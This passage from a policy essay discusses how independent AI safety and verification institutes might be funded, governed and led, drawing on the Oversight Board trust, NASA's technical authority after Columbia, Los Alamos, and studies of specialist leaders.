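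The institute would also work without access to the companies' models, since it would study the incentives of companies and governments rather than the capabilities of particular models. Companies therefore could not pressure it by threatening to withdraw access. A body that tests models needs that access, so it cannot copy this part of the plan.

Wallsten's precedent is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, including George Cowan and Murray Gell-Mann, founded it in 1984 to study complex systems. It has a small resident faculty and a large network of researchers employed elsewhere. Companies pay for access to its ideas under rules that keep them from directing the research. The institute has survived for four decades outside government and the universities. However, it generally avoids policy, which Wallsten's institute would exist to inform.

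Santa Fe is a less encouraging precedent for funding. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, but forty years later it runs on $9 million to $11 million a year, and Wallsten reports operating deficits in 2022 and 2023. He sensibly adds an $800,000 annual contingency to his own budget and assumes no endowment income. Even with his $250 million endowment, the margin would be thin. The trustees would have $12.5 million a year if they spent 5 per cent of it, but at 4 per cent they would have $10 million, which is $1.6 million less than the budget. To spend 5 per cent indefinitely without shrinking the fund, they would have to earn 5 per cent above inflation after fees.

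Wallsten discusses at length why he might be wrong. Rules for AI development can entrench the largest companies, so research that encourages such rules could do harm. Controlling AI may require controlling computing in general, which few countries would accept. It might be better to adapt the institutions that already govern aviation and shipping, or to support several small bodies with different approaches. He answers that the field has too few researchers to spread around yet. He also concedes that AI may not present the kind of well-defined problem that an institute can solve.

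His general reply is that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could cost far more. The $12 million figure understates the possible waste, because donors who pay annually can stop once they see that they were wrong, but donors who have made an irrevocable gift of $250 million cannot take it back. The objections mostly concern the value of the research, so somebody who accepts all of them could still use his legal design for a different kind of safety research.

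### Constraining the founders

In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians can control an agency through the procedures they write when they create it. Politicians cannot watch an agency closely, and they may lose office before it does anything they dislike. So they write procedures that favour the groups they care about, for example by deciding whom the agency must consult and what evidence it must consider. The agency then tends to reach decisions its creators would have liked, even after they have left office and without anyone giving an order.

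Wallsten applies the argument to private founders, whose choice of board, appointment rules and research mandate will shape an institute more than any later declaration of independence. Suppose an AI company endows an institute to study "misuse of AI by criminals" and picks the first five trustees, who then pick their successors. Even if the company never intervenes after that, the institute will not study accidents caused by the company's own models, because its mandate does not cover them, and the trustees will probably appoint people much like themselves.

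Founders therefore have to limit their own influence while they still have it. Wallsten recommends transparency, rules on conflicts of interest and ways for outsiders to challenge the institute. Founders could also publish the draft charter for comment before donors transfer any money, let a body with no tie to the donors nominate most of the first trustees, and give those trustees short terms. These measures give other people a chance to object before the charter becomes hard to change, though they don't make the founders neutral.

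### What an irrevocable trust leaves with the funder

In an irrevocable trust, a funder (the *settlor*) gives property to trustees and cannot take it back. The trustees must use it for the purpose set out in a written agreement. Delaware allows such trusts for non-charitable purposes. Business Law Today (2019) explains that Delaware law also lets the settlor divide the work among several trustees and change, or in some cases remove, their usual legal duties.

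Facebook, now Meta, used this law in October 2019 to fund its Oversight Board through a trust. The board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The first contribution was $130 million. The board later announced another $150 million, which the trust could spend only on funding, managing and overseeing the board. A trust company holds the money, and three to six individual trustees direct its use. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust reviews the board's budget and formally appoints and removes board members. Meta therefore cannot reclaim the money or dismiss a member itself if it dislikes a ruling.

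Under the current trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2025), Meta nevertheless keeps a good deal of power. It fills vacancies among the individual trustees and names their chair. The trustees need its consent to amend the agreement or the board's charter. Meta can swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, though the trustees decide what counts as equal. Nobody has to add money to the trust, apart from an exception in a clause on liability.

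The lack of a duty to add money has mattered most so far. On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year. The company had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028 and told members that it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases to the board, which can weaken an overseer even if its funding stays the same.

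On 28 May Carozza, co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, announced new funding to secure the board's operations through 2028. His *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* adds that Meta will keep referring difficult cases to the board, but it does not give the amount of funding. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million. Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The new commitment does not cover 2029 or later.

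Irrevocability protected only the money Meta had already given. The trust prepaid the board's costs but was too small to serve as an endowment. To earn $30 million a year at 4 per cent, it would have needed $750 million, but Meta's first two contributions came to $280 million. Wallsten's paper, which appeared shortly before the Platformer report, treats the board as the best existing model of independent funding. The legal structure deserves some of that praise, but an institute that copied it with too little capital would have to ask its founder for more money within a few years.

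The board may not have to depend on one company, because the trust's stated purpose covers content decisions on "one or more online platforms". Platformer reports that the trust might set up a new body to work for other companies. A safety institute should ask for a similarly broad purpose, so that it can look for other work if its founder loses interest.

### What an endowment costs in accountability

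A large enough endowment protects researchers from donors who dislike their findings, but it equally protects them from donors who have noticed that their work is poor. Funders of most research bodies usually penalize poor work by not renewing their support. An endowed institute lacks that check, and if it is private, voters cannot replace its leaders either.

The trustees and the courts still oversee the institute, as does the state attorney general if it is an American charity. Courts and attorneys general can act when someone steals or misuses the money, but they can do little about an institute that spends honestly on research nobody needs. Trustees who choose their own successors may be slow to admit that the research isn't needed.

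Wallsten wants regular reviews by outsiders who have no stake in the institute's survival or in winning the next review contract. If the institute's research has not clearly informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years, he thinks the founders' design is wrong and should be revised or abandoned. But he does not name anyone who could order this against the trustees' wishes, or say where the $250 million would go. The founding document should settle both points. It could, for example, let an outside scientific academy replace the trustees after two bad reviews, but only on grounds of the quality of the work or the conduct of the staff.

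A partial endowment is probably the better compromise for most bodies. Wallsten calculates that $50 million would yield $2.5 million a year at 5 per cent, which is the amount he budgets for the ten senior scholars. Donors who lost confidence could still withhold money for visitors, meetings and expansion, but they could not cut off the senior scholars' funding.

### Licensed verification bodies

An endowment is less practical for a body that has to test every new model, because the work grows with the industry. The AI companies are the obvious source of money, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient tester. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of their own securities,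 and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

American lawmakers have taken up the idea of private verification bodies that a public authority approves. The laws and bills differ mainly in whether anybody has to use them:

| Law or proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers of advanced models from 2028, by auditors financially independent of them |
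| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Creates a state designation for verification bodies, but no developer has to use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five bodies; companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | The US institute would license bodies to audit the most advanced models twice a year |
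| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large developers would undergo assessment every six months by bodies licensed through the Commerce Department |

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for testing without choosing who tests them. A law would make the companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign the testers and pay them when they completed agreed stages of work, whatever they found. Neither the companies nor the testers would help govern the administrator. People who own shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, could not assess it. Testers could not sell advice to the companies they test, and those who did bad work could lose their licences. If a company withheld evidence, the tester could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding evidence.

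These safeguards fit the problem well and are stronger than those in the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. But all four authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, which a guaranteed fund would presumably help. Nobody has yet tried the complete arrangement on AI, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary bodies, including the fund's administrator, do not exist yet or lack the mandate. They also warn that the few qualified evaluators often share friends, former employers and opinions with the companies' staff, and rules about shares and fees can do little about that.

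Their main model for the fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American companies and is funded by compulsory fees. Its history is also a warning about political pressure. At first, the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for cause, and the President's power to remove the commissioners was similarly limited. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down this double protection, which was the modern equivalent of the two layers of boards that Truman had objected to.

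Both federal proposals would put licensing inside the Commerce Department, where the US institute has already lost its freedom to publish. A tester could be financially independent of every AI company and still fear losing its licence after a report that embarrassed the administration. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be non-governmental, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. If Congress prefers a government licensor, it should at least write the grounds for revoking a licence into the statute. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 lists two such grounds, compromised independence and obsolete methods.

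## Dividing decisions between administrators and scientists

A research body's legal form largely determines who can close it or cut its funding, but not who makes routine decisions such as whether to repeat a test, whom to hire or when to publish. A superior who wants to weaken a finding can often do so through one of these decisions, because outsiders rarely hear about them.

The best protection is to assign every recurring decision to one owner, in writing, before researchers produce a difficult finding. The owner makes the decision and answers for it. Anyone else who needs a say gets a weaker right, either *consultation* or a *veto*. People with a right of consultation must be told about the decision early enough to object, and the owner must reply but can still go ahead. People with a veto can stop the decision. Vetoes need tight limits because their holders can stop work without answering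 for the delay. For example, a security officer might have ten working days to block a paragraph that would help an attacker, but no right to block one that merely embarrasses the government.

The distinction between administrative and scientific authority roughly indicates who should make which decisions, but many decisions involve both. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, NASA and the universities have all had to divide authority over such decisions.

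### Groves and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos

In early 1943 the US Army was setting up a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the atomic bomb. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the whole bomb project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was to direct the laboratory. Groves reported to a Military Policy Committee of senior officers, with Vannevar Bush as chairman and the chemist James Conant as his deputy.

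The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of 25 February (Groves and Conant, 1943) divided responsibility for the laboratory. Oppenheimer would conduct the scientific work so as to reach the committee's goals as early as possible, so the committee chose the goals and he chose the methods. An army commander who reported to Groves would look after the soldiers, the guards and the civilians' living conditions. The laboratory would hire and buy through a contract between the War Department and the University of California. Conant would advise on research and guarantee access to scientists elsewhere.

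The letter made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, although people often summarise the arrangement as Groves handling security while Oppenheimer handled science. The army's guards would enforce the precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. Giving him this responsibility was probably wise, since a director who answers for secrecy has a reason to look for rules that scientists can work under.

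The letter had a paragraph on the need for close cooperation but no procedure for resolving disagreements. If cooperation had failed, Groves or the committee would presumably have decided. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, 1943), written that June, described the general as in charge of "all the development and manufacturing aspects" of the work.

One disagreement was about whether the scientists should be army officers. That was the early plan, and Oppenheimer accepted Groves's reasons for it. Then he tried to recruit Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi from a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither thought a military environment suited research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and other scientists feared that a military chain of command would lead to bad scientific decisions.

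Groves and Conant wrote their letter at Oppenheimer's request, partly to calm these fears, and let him show it to recruits. They promised that the laboratory would stay civilian until at least January 1944. After that, the work would become more dangerous and officers would take it over, though no civilian would have to accept a commission. The army never carried out this second stage, and the laboratory stayed civilian throughout the war.

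The scientists won because Groves needed them and they could refuse to come. AI safety researchers who could earn more at a company have similar leverage over a government institute. They should use it before they sign a contract. An institute that wants to recruit them should let them read beforehand how it divides authority between administrators and scientists.

The other disagreement was about *compartmentalisation*, the rule that each person should know only what their own task requires. Groves favoured it because a spy in one group would then learn little about the rest. Oppenheimer thought it slowed the physics. On 11 March 1943, he invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference at the laboratory because information had been so compartmentalised that they would gain from "a leisurely and thorough discussion" (Oppenheimer, 1943, *Oppenheimer’s Invitation to Fermi*).

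Oppenheimer largely got his way inside the laboratory, where scientists discussed the whole problem at regular meetings. Groves strictly limited their contact with the project's other sites. Edward Condon, one of Oppenheimer's two administrative officers, "violently disagreed" with the security arrangements, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, and he resigned that spring. In May David Hawkins, a philosopher, took a new post coordinating non-technical administration and dealing with the army commander, so that the scientists did not have to.

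Los Alamos is an encouraging precedent for cases where administrators and scientists want the same thing. Groves had no motive to suppress an unwelcome result, because a mistake in the physics would have given him a bomb that didn't work. But a safety institute's superiors may benefit, at least for a while, if its researchers are wrong or silent. The institute therefore needs firm rules, not just an appeal to cooperation.

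### The Columbia investigation

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

The board's main objection was that the Space Shuttle Program held all the authority over the schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The program could therefore excuse itself from a rule when enforcing it would delay a launch, and it often did. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten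 years.

NASA had safety staff, but the shuttle programme paid for them. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's field centres, so the experts depended for their livelihoods on the managers they were supposed to check. One safety official in Houston had four roles spread across the field centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and his duties included independently assessing his own activities. In March 2001, NASA's inspector general pointed out that his job overlapped almost entirely with another manager's.

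The foam problem shows how this affected the agency's judgement. By the board's count, foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten. After a piece damaged a booster rocket in October 2002, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that it would not happen again on the next flight. Programme managers had recorded earlier losses of this kind as anomalies, but they didn't do so for the October incident. They assigned the tank engineers an "action" to investigate it, and the deadline slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

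While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The board thought the managers should have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe. In its view, this could happen without an improper order, because cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally" when safety staff lacked their own funding and analysis.

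The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told the press, as Warwick reported.

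People with this kind of authority don't answer for delays, so they can keep asking for more tests even if the launch never happens. The board accepted that risk because NASA had erred so badly in the other direction. A safety institute can reduce the risk by letting a superior overrule a demand for more testing, provided the superior does so in writing and takes responsibility for the result.

The board's reasoning also applies when the person in charge is a scientist. Many of the shuttle's managers were engineers, and they were still under pressure to meet the launch schedule. If an AI institute put a distinguished scientist in charge of both its testing standards and its delivery dates, that scientist would face the same conflict as a career manager.

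### How NASA's technical authority has worked

NASA at first gave the authority to individual experts rather than to a department. By 2005 its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, had issued warrants to 44 specialists, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Their funding came from a general pool, and they did not report to programme managers. Even the most junior employee needed only two complaints to reach Geveden. He said people felt that the system was putting engineering "back on equal footing with project management".

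The warrants lasted about a year in that form. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the ordinary engineering departments of the field centres but kept the duties separate. Engineers outside the programme would set the requirements for safe operation, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and a separate safety office would check the manager's claim. The administrator would be the only superior these chains of command shared.

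NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, published by 2008, describe the resulting system, which had separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. A project did not pay its engineering authority's salary, and the managers of the field centre's engineering department signed that person's annual appraisal. Both rules matter because a boss who cannot cut someone's pay may still be able to end their career with a bad review.

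The authority's power depended on who had set the requirement. Suppose NASA requires every pressure tank to withstand twice its working pressure, and a project decides to build one that withstands three times. The project can later return to two without asking the authority, but if it wants to use a tank that withstands only one and a half times, it has to ask, and the authority's answer is binding. The project manager can then accept the answer, withdraw the request or appeal.

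A safety institute could copy this almost exactly. It might require at least 20 expert testers in any study of biological risk. A lead researcher who had planned for 30 could cut the number to 20 without asking, but would need the chief scientist's permission to use 12.

Appeals at NASA go up both chains of command, level by level, until two people agree or the administrator decides. While an appeal is pending, a manager can generally carry on "at risk" with the disputed decision, as long as the people who will hear the appeal know first. That may be sensible for a design change that engineers can later reverse, but it would be a poor rule for publishing instructions that help attackers, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. In that case the work should stop during the appeal, which should have a short deadline so that an objector can't win by waiting.

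The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so the new authority doesn't explain all of that record, and perhaps not most of it.

NASA kept the technical authority after the shuttle retired, which is a better sign of its value. In 2017 the agency began to review whether the authority was still doing what the Columbia investigators had intended. The review team first recommended narrowing it, but NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior managers preserved both its scope and its independent funding after hearing comments. They also ordered staff to look for gaps in the funding, clarify who did what, and explain to the workforce how to pursue a dissent. It is a little worrying that roles and the dissent process still needed explaining 15 years after the accident.

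In June 2024, several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on another spacecraft after more than eight months. According to The Spokesman-Review, NASA's outside safety advisers could not tell how someone had decided to waive a requirement on some of the thrusters without the data to justify it. Before the launch, the advisers had asked about responsibility for such risks and were assured that everyone understood it.

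NASA investigators found that the agency had at times overridden technical concerns because it wanted two companies carrying crews, Aerospace America reports. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said when he released their findings in February 2026 that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". He also said that NASA had kept too much distance from Boeing's work to know the Starliner capsule well enough to certify it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). That month the safety advisers listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, NASA reported.

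Separate funding and the power to make binding rulings are worth having, but they don't give safety staff enough information to rule well. The Columbia investigators noticed that the old safety staff had this problem, arguing in meetings against people who nearly always knew more. An AI institute that relies on a company's summary of the company's own tests will be in the same position, even if the institute's salaries are independently funded.

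### Universities and the Haldane principle

American universities rely less on binding rulings and more on a presumption about whose judgment should normally prevail. The usual reference is the 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors drew up with national associations of universities and governing boards. It gives the faculty primary responsibility for research, teaching methods, the curriculum, and the appointment and dismissal of academics. It makes the board responsible for the endowment and for obtaining funds, and the president responsible for managing the institution.

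Although the faculty has primary responsibility for these subjects, the board keeps the final decision. It should overrule the faculty only in exceptional circumstances and should explain why. The Statement also accepts that budgets may limit what the faculty can have. It is guidance rather than law, so its force depends on each university's own rules.

The duty to give reasons is worth borrowing, because an honest administrator can meet it with little effort. The faculty's control over hiring and dismissal is less suitable for a small safety institute. If 15 researchers choose their own colleagues, they may keep out anyone who doubts their approach. Many professors also have tenure, which protects them when they quarrel with a university president, while a researcher on a two-year contract has no similar protection.

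Under Britain's *Haldane principle*, researchers rather than politicians should choose which research projects receive public money. It is named after Richard Haldane, a politician whose committee reported on the organisation of government in 1918. Parliament put a version into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review.

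The statutory version gives ministers a lot of discretion. They must "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, so they must consider it but don't always have to follow it. They decide how much money to give and on what terms, and can direct how the funder divides it. A minister can move £50 million from astronomy to AI safety, but should not pick the laboratory that gets it.

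The principle covers the choice of proposals but not whether researchers may publish what they find. The statutory duty also does not apply to research that a ministry does itself. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, so its staff could not rely on the Act if a minister cancelled one of their projects.

### Who should decide what in a safety institute

The table below sets out a suggested division of decisions for a public institute that tests AI models. The institute has a head, a chief scientist who sets testing standards, an operations director and a security officer. The chief scientist should have no targets for the number or speed of reports, for the reasons the Columbia investigators gave, and someone other than the operations director should write the chief scientist's appraisal. The table leaves out the decision to release a model, which belongs to the company that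 made it.

| Decision | Owner | What others can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad research agenda | The minister or governing board | The chief scientist must have a chance to comment, and changes apply only to new work | Whoever answers to the public for the money should choose which problems it addresses |
| Projects within the agenda | The chief scientist | The head can comment on cost | It takes expertise to tell which projects could succeed |
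| Test methods | The lead researcher on each study | The chief scientist can veto anything below the institute's minimum standards | The lead researcher knows the study best but should not excuse their own shortcuts |
| Conclusions | The lead researcher | Outside reviewers and the company can comment, but neither can veto | A superior who can change a conclusion can be pressed to change it |
| Publication date | The chief scientist, who declares a report finished; it appears 20 working days later | Ministers and the company get advance notice | A fixed interval stops people from choosing a date for convenience |
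| Removal of dangerous details | The security officer | The lead researcher can appeal to a panel that includes outside scientists | The officer answers for leaks but has no reason to control the conclusion |
| Hiring researchers | The chief scientist | The operations director checks pay and employment law; the security officer can veto on stated grounds | Scientists are the best judges of scientific ability |
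| Dismissal | The head, with written reasons | An outside scientific panel must agree if the stated reason is poor research | Misconduct is a management matter, but a complaint about quality can disguise a dispute over a finding |
| Security of models and data | The security officer | The lead researcher can propose a safer way to do the same test | A leak would harm people outside the institute |
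| The institute's total budget | The head | The chief scientist can comment; the board approves it | One person has to answer for the whole sum |
| Spending within a project | The lead researcher, up to an agreed limit | The operations director can veto illegal or unbudgeted purchases | Researchers should not need a manager's permission for each extra test |
| Terms of access to a company's models | The head | The chief scientist can veto terms that restrict methods or conclusions | Negotiation is an administrative job, but bad terms can decide a result in advance |

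One objection to giving the lead researcher the final say over conclusions is that a stubborn researcher could publish a mistake under the institute's name. NASA's rules partly address this problem by requiring a technical authority to consult other engineers and present their shared view instead of a personal one. An institute could require the same consultation and let colleagues who still disagree attach a signed dissent. Nobody above the lead researcher would edit the conclusion.

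The research agenda is also harder to divide than it looks in the table. A minister who chooses cybersecurity as a topic has set an agenda, but if the minister adds that researchers may use only tests that take less than a week, he or she has started to choose methods. The board should send instructions that restrict methods in this way back to the chief scientist.

Dividing decisions between administrators and scientists works only if people know who decides what. A new administrator can check this by separately asking everyone involved in the last five important decisions who made each one. If their answers differ, either the organisation chart is wrong or people don't know what it says.

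### When budgets overrule science

A manager who controls the money can undermine a scientific judgement without disputing it. Suppose a lead researcher finds that a model helps people grow a pathogen and asks for $60,000 to repeat the test with a second group of biologists. The operations director says there is no money this quarter. A month later, the organisation's head calls the finding "preliminary" because nobody has repeated the test.

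A single refusal to fund further testing may be honest, since budgets run out, but a pattern of refusals is more informative. An auditor can list every request for further testing over two years and compare the refusals with the initial results. If managers usually paid to check alarming results but not reassuring ones, or kept calling unrepeated findings weak after refusing to fund the repeat, they were using the budget to judge the science. Moving money away from a project soon after a draft circulates is another sign.

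The simplest remedy is to set aside money before testing starts so that every serious finding can be repeated once. Each report can also list the tests that its researchers asked for but did not get. Readers will then know why the evidence is thin, and a manager will have to defend the refusal in public.

### When nobody owns a decision

When people share responsibility for a problem, each often thinks someone else is dealing with it. The Columbia investigators found that the shuttle's orbiter office sometimes handled the falling foam and the fuel tank office sometimes did. After some flights, no office treated the foam as an anomaly. The office that was supposed to coordinate their work had no continuous responsibility for the foam.

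This kind of failure shows in the paperwork before it does damage. The same item appears in the minutes month after month with a later deadline or a different name beside it. People write that a committee "noted" a risk, but nobody can say who accepted it. The unexplained waiver for Starliner's thrusters is an example.

A committee can give good advice, but one member should sign the decision and record when it expires. If NASA's waivers had lapsed after three years unless renewed, an engineer would at least have had to look at them again.

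### When scientists block legal and security duties

Scientists can also overstep their authority. An evaluator might store functional attack code on a personal laptop because the secure computers are slow, and call the security officer's objection an attack on scientific freedom. A researcher might refuse to sign a conflict-of-interest form, or give a friend at another laboratory access to a model that a company had lent on strict terms. The rules on security, conflicts of interest and model access don't affect what a researcher may conclude, and a serious leak could lead every company to withdraw its models.

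Researchers may be evading administrative rules if they leave security checks overdue, repeatedly request exemptions, or invoke their independence when asked for receipts. An administrator should first find out whether the rule is workable, because people will evade a rule that makes honest work impossible. The physicist Edward Condon, for example, had a serious concern in 1943 that secrecy would keep scientists apart.

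If a security rule is reasonable and applies regardless of what a test finds, the security officer should be able to enforce it immediately, with an appeal afterwards. The officer should also have to offer a lawful way to finish the test, because a refusal alone would stop the research. For example, if attack code can't stay on a laptop, the institute has to provide a secure computer fast enough to run it.

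## Choosing who leads: a specialist, a general manager or both

The head of a safety institute is usually the first to respond when a minister or a company complains about a report, however the institute divides its decisions. Written rules can stop the head from editing a report's conclusions, but defending them takes judgement and courage that rules can't provide.

A board can appoint a specialist, who has done the kind of research the institute does, or a *non-specialist executive*, who has no training in the institute's field. It can also appoint one of each and divide the work between them.

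### What each kind of leader offers

A specialist can recognise a bad argument for suppressing a result. Suppose evaluators find that a model helps people break into computer networks. The company replies that the test was unfair because the evaluators gave the model software that ordinary customers don't have. That objection is weak if attackers could easily build the same software, and a specialist would know whether they could. A non-specialist has to ask somebody, and may hold the report back while waiting for an answer.

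Specialists may also find it easier to recruit researchers and keep their respect. Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, interviewed 26 heads of British and American universities about why having a scholar in charge might help. They mentioned credibility most often. "You have to know the game; if not you lack credibility," said one who had also been dean of a business school. They also said that a scholar understands what the university is for, sets a high standard by example, and shows possible recruits that research matters there. University heads are not neutral on this question, but the argument about recruits is plausible for a safety institute that cannot match companies' pay.

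A general manager may know how to get a budget through a legislature and which official to call if it stalls. They may also have run a payroll, handled a grievance and closed a failing project, which many distinguished researchers have never done.

An outsider's other advantage is having no stake in a school of research. AI safety researchers disagree about which work matters, and a director who became known for one kind of test may keep funding it after it stops being useful. Similarly, Pilny and Roesel (2020) found that German state health ministers who had trained as doctors increased hospitals' capacity and funding, but the hospitals produced little more and their productivity grew more slowly. Hospital doctors tended to become more satisfied with their jobs under these ministers.

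Both kinds of leader can start the job with obligations to outsiders. AI specialists have often worked for the companies whose models they would test, and some still own shares in those companies. A non-specialist with good political contacts may have been given the job because of one of those contacts, and may feel indebted to that person.

### Scholars in charge of universities

The best-known evidence for specialist leaders comes from Amanda Goodall, a management researcher. She studied 55 British research universities and the 157 people who led them over about twenty years. She counted how often other researchers had cited each leader's work and adjusted the count for the leader's field. She then compared this score with how many of the university's departments won top grades in the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001.

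The leaders of the five universities that improved most averaged a score of 13.6, against 3.1 for the leaders of the five that improved least. Across all the universities, a leader's score ten points higher in the early 1990s was associated with gaining about 2.4 more top-graded departments by 2001. Controlling for the university's income and the leader's age and field made little difference. But leaders' scores in 1996 did not significantly predict improvement over the following five years. Goodall suggests that a leader needs more than five years to change a university. That may be right, but she also found a significant association over only four years, from 1992 to 1996.

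*Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010 and measured each department's share of articles in 11 selective journals. When a head's citations were one standard deviation above the average, the department's output later rose by half a standard deviation. The benefit shrank as citations increased, and the number of papers a head had published did not predict the department's output.

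One weakness is that Goodall and colleagues used citation counts from 2012, after the period they studied. A department's success may have led more people to read and cite its former head, which could explain part of the link between the head's citations and the department's performance.

### Doctors in charge of hospitals

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) took the top 100 American hospitals for cancer, for digestive disorders and for heart treatment in a 2009 magazine ranking and checked whether each chief executive had trained in medicine. Hospitals led by physicians scored eight or nine points higher on a 100-point quality scale, a sizeable gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, however, the chief executive's training accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores.

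*Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* found the same pattern in the 2022–23 edition of the ranking. Physicians led 118 of the 546 institutions, and those 118 had 1.59 times the odds of a higher rank. However, the ranking depends partly on a survey of doctors, who may favor hospitals run by doctors, so repeating Goodall's comparison with a later edition does not remove that possible bias.

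Other measures give weaker results. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) used patients' ratings of 1,759 hospitals and safety grades for 1,824. After adjusting for differences such as size and ownership, it found no statistically significant advantage for hospitals led by physicians. Their advantage in patients' willingness to recommend the hospital came close to significance, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

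Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020) studied 370 German hospitals and found that those led by physicians had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Hospitals led by people with business or economics degrees had better results in hip and knee surgery and probably stronger finances.

*Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) reviewed eight studies. Four favoured medical leaders, and three had mixed results or found no difference. One favoured non-medical leaders, but it measured hospital performance by presence on the web, so it deserves little weight. All eight compared different hospitals at one point in time, which makes it hard to tell how much the leaders affected performance.

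A reform in Chile provides better evidence about causes. From 2004 the government gradually replaced discretionary appointment of senior officials with open competition and raised their pay. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) compared public hospitals that had adopted the system with those that had not yet done so. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8 per cent within three years, from a starting rate of 2.6 per cent, or roughly two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

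Before the reform, 99 per cent of the chief executives were doctors. The new system mostly replaced doctors who had no management training, and the improvement came largely from hospitals whose new heads had such training. Doctors with management training did as well as other trained managers. Muñoz and Otero caution that the training may not be the cause, since better managers may be more likely to study management. They also cite research by Janke, Propper and Sadun on English hospitals that found little sign that chief executives affected performance.

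### Why strong institutions have strong scholars

Famous scholars would tend to lead famous universities even if leaders made no difference, because both can choose from the best options. Hospitals show the same sorting. Among the hospitals with patient ratings that See and colleagues studied, 24 per cent of those with physician chief executives belonged to the national council of teaching hospitals, against 5 per cent of the others. Teaching hospitals differ from small local ones in many ways besides their leaders.

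Goodall acknowledges the problem in both studies. In the university study, she tried to address it by measuring leaders first and results later. She also checked whether universities that did well in 1992 had more highly cited leaders in 2001, and found no significant link. These checks help, but they can't rule out a common cause. A governing board that has decided to spend heavily on research may hire a prominent scientist as part of that plan, and the university might have improved under another leader too.

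The results apply only loosely to a small safety institute. A university president rarely reads a draft paper, while the head of an institute with 15 researchers may read every report, so the ability to judge research probably matters more at the institute. But a university also has finance officers and lawyers who can make up for a president's poor management, whereas the head of a small institute who forgets to renew contracts can lose half the staff.

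Citations are also a poor guide to skill in AI safety, because companies and governments keep some of the best testing work secret. More importantly, none of these studies measured whether a leader resisted pressure to change a finding. They support hiring people who understand the work, but a distinguished scholar could still give in when a minister objects to a result.

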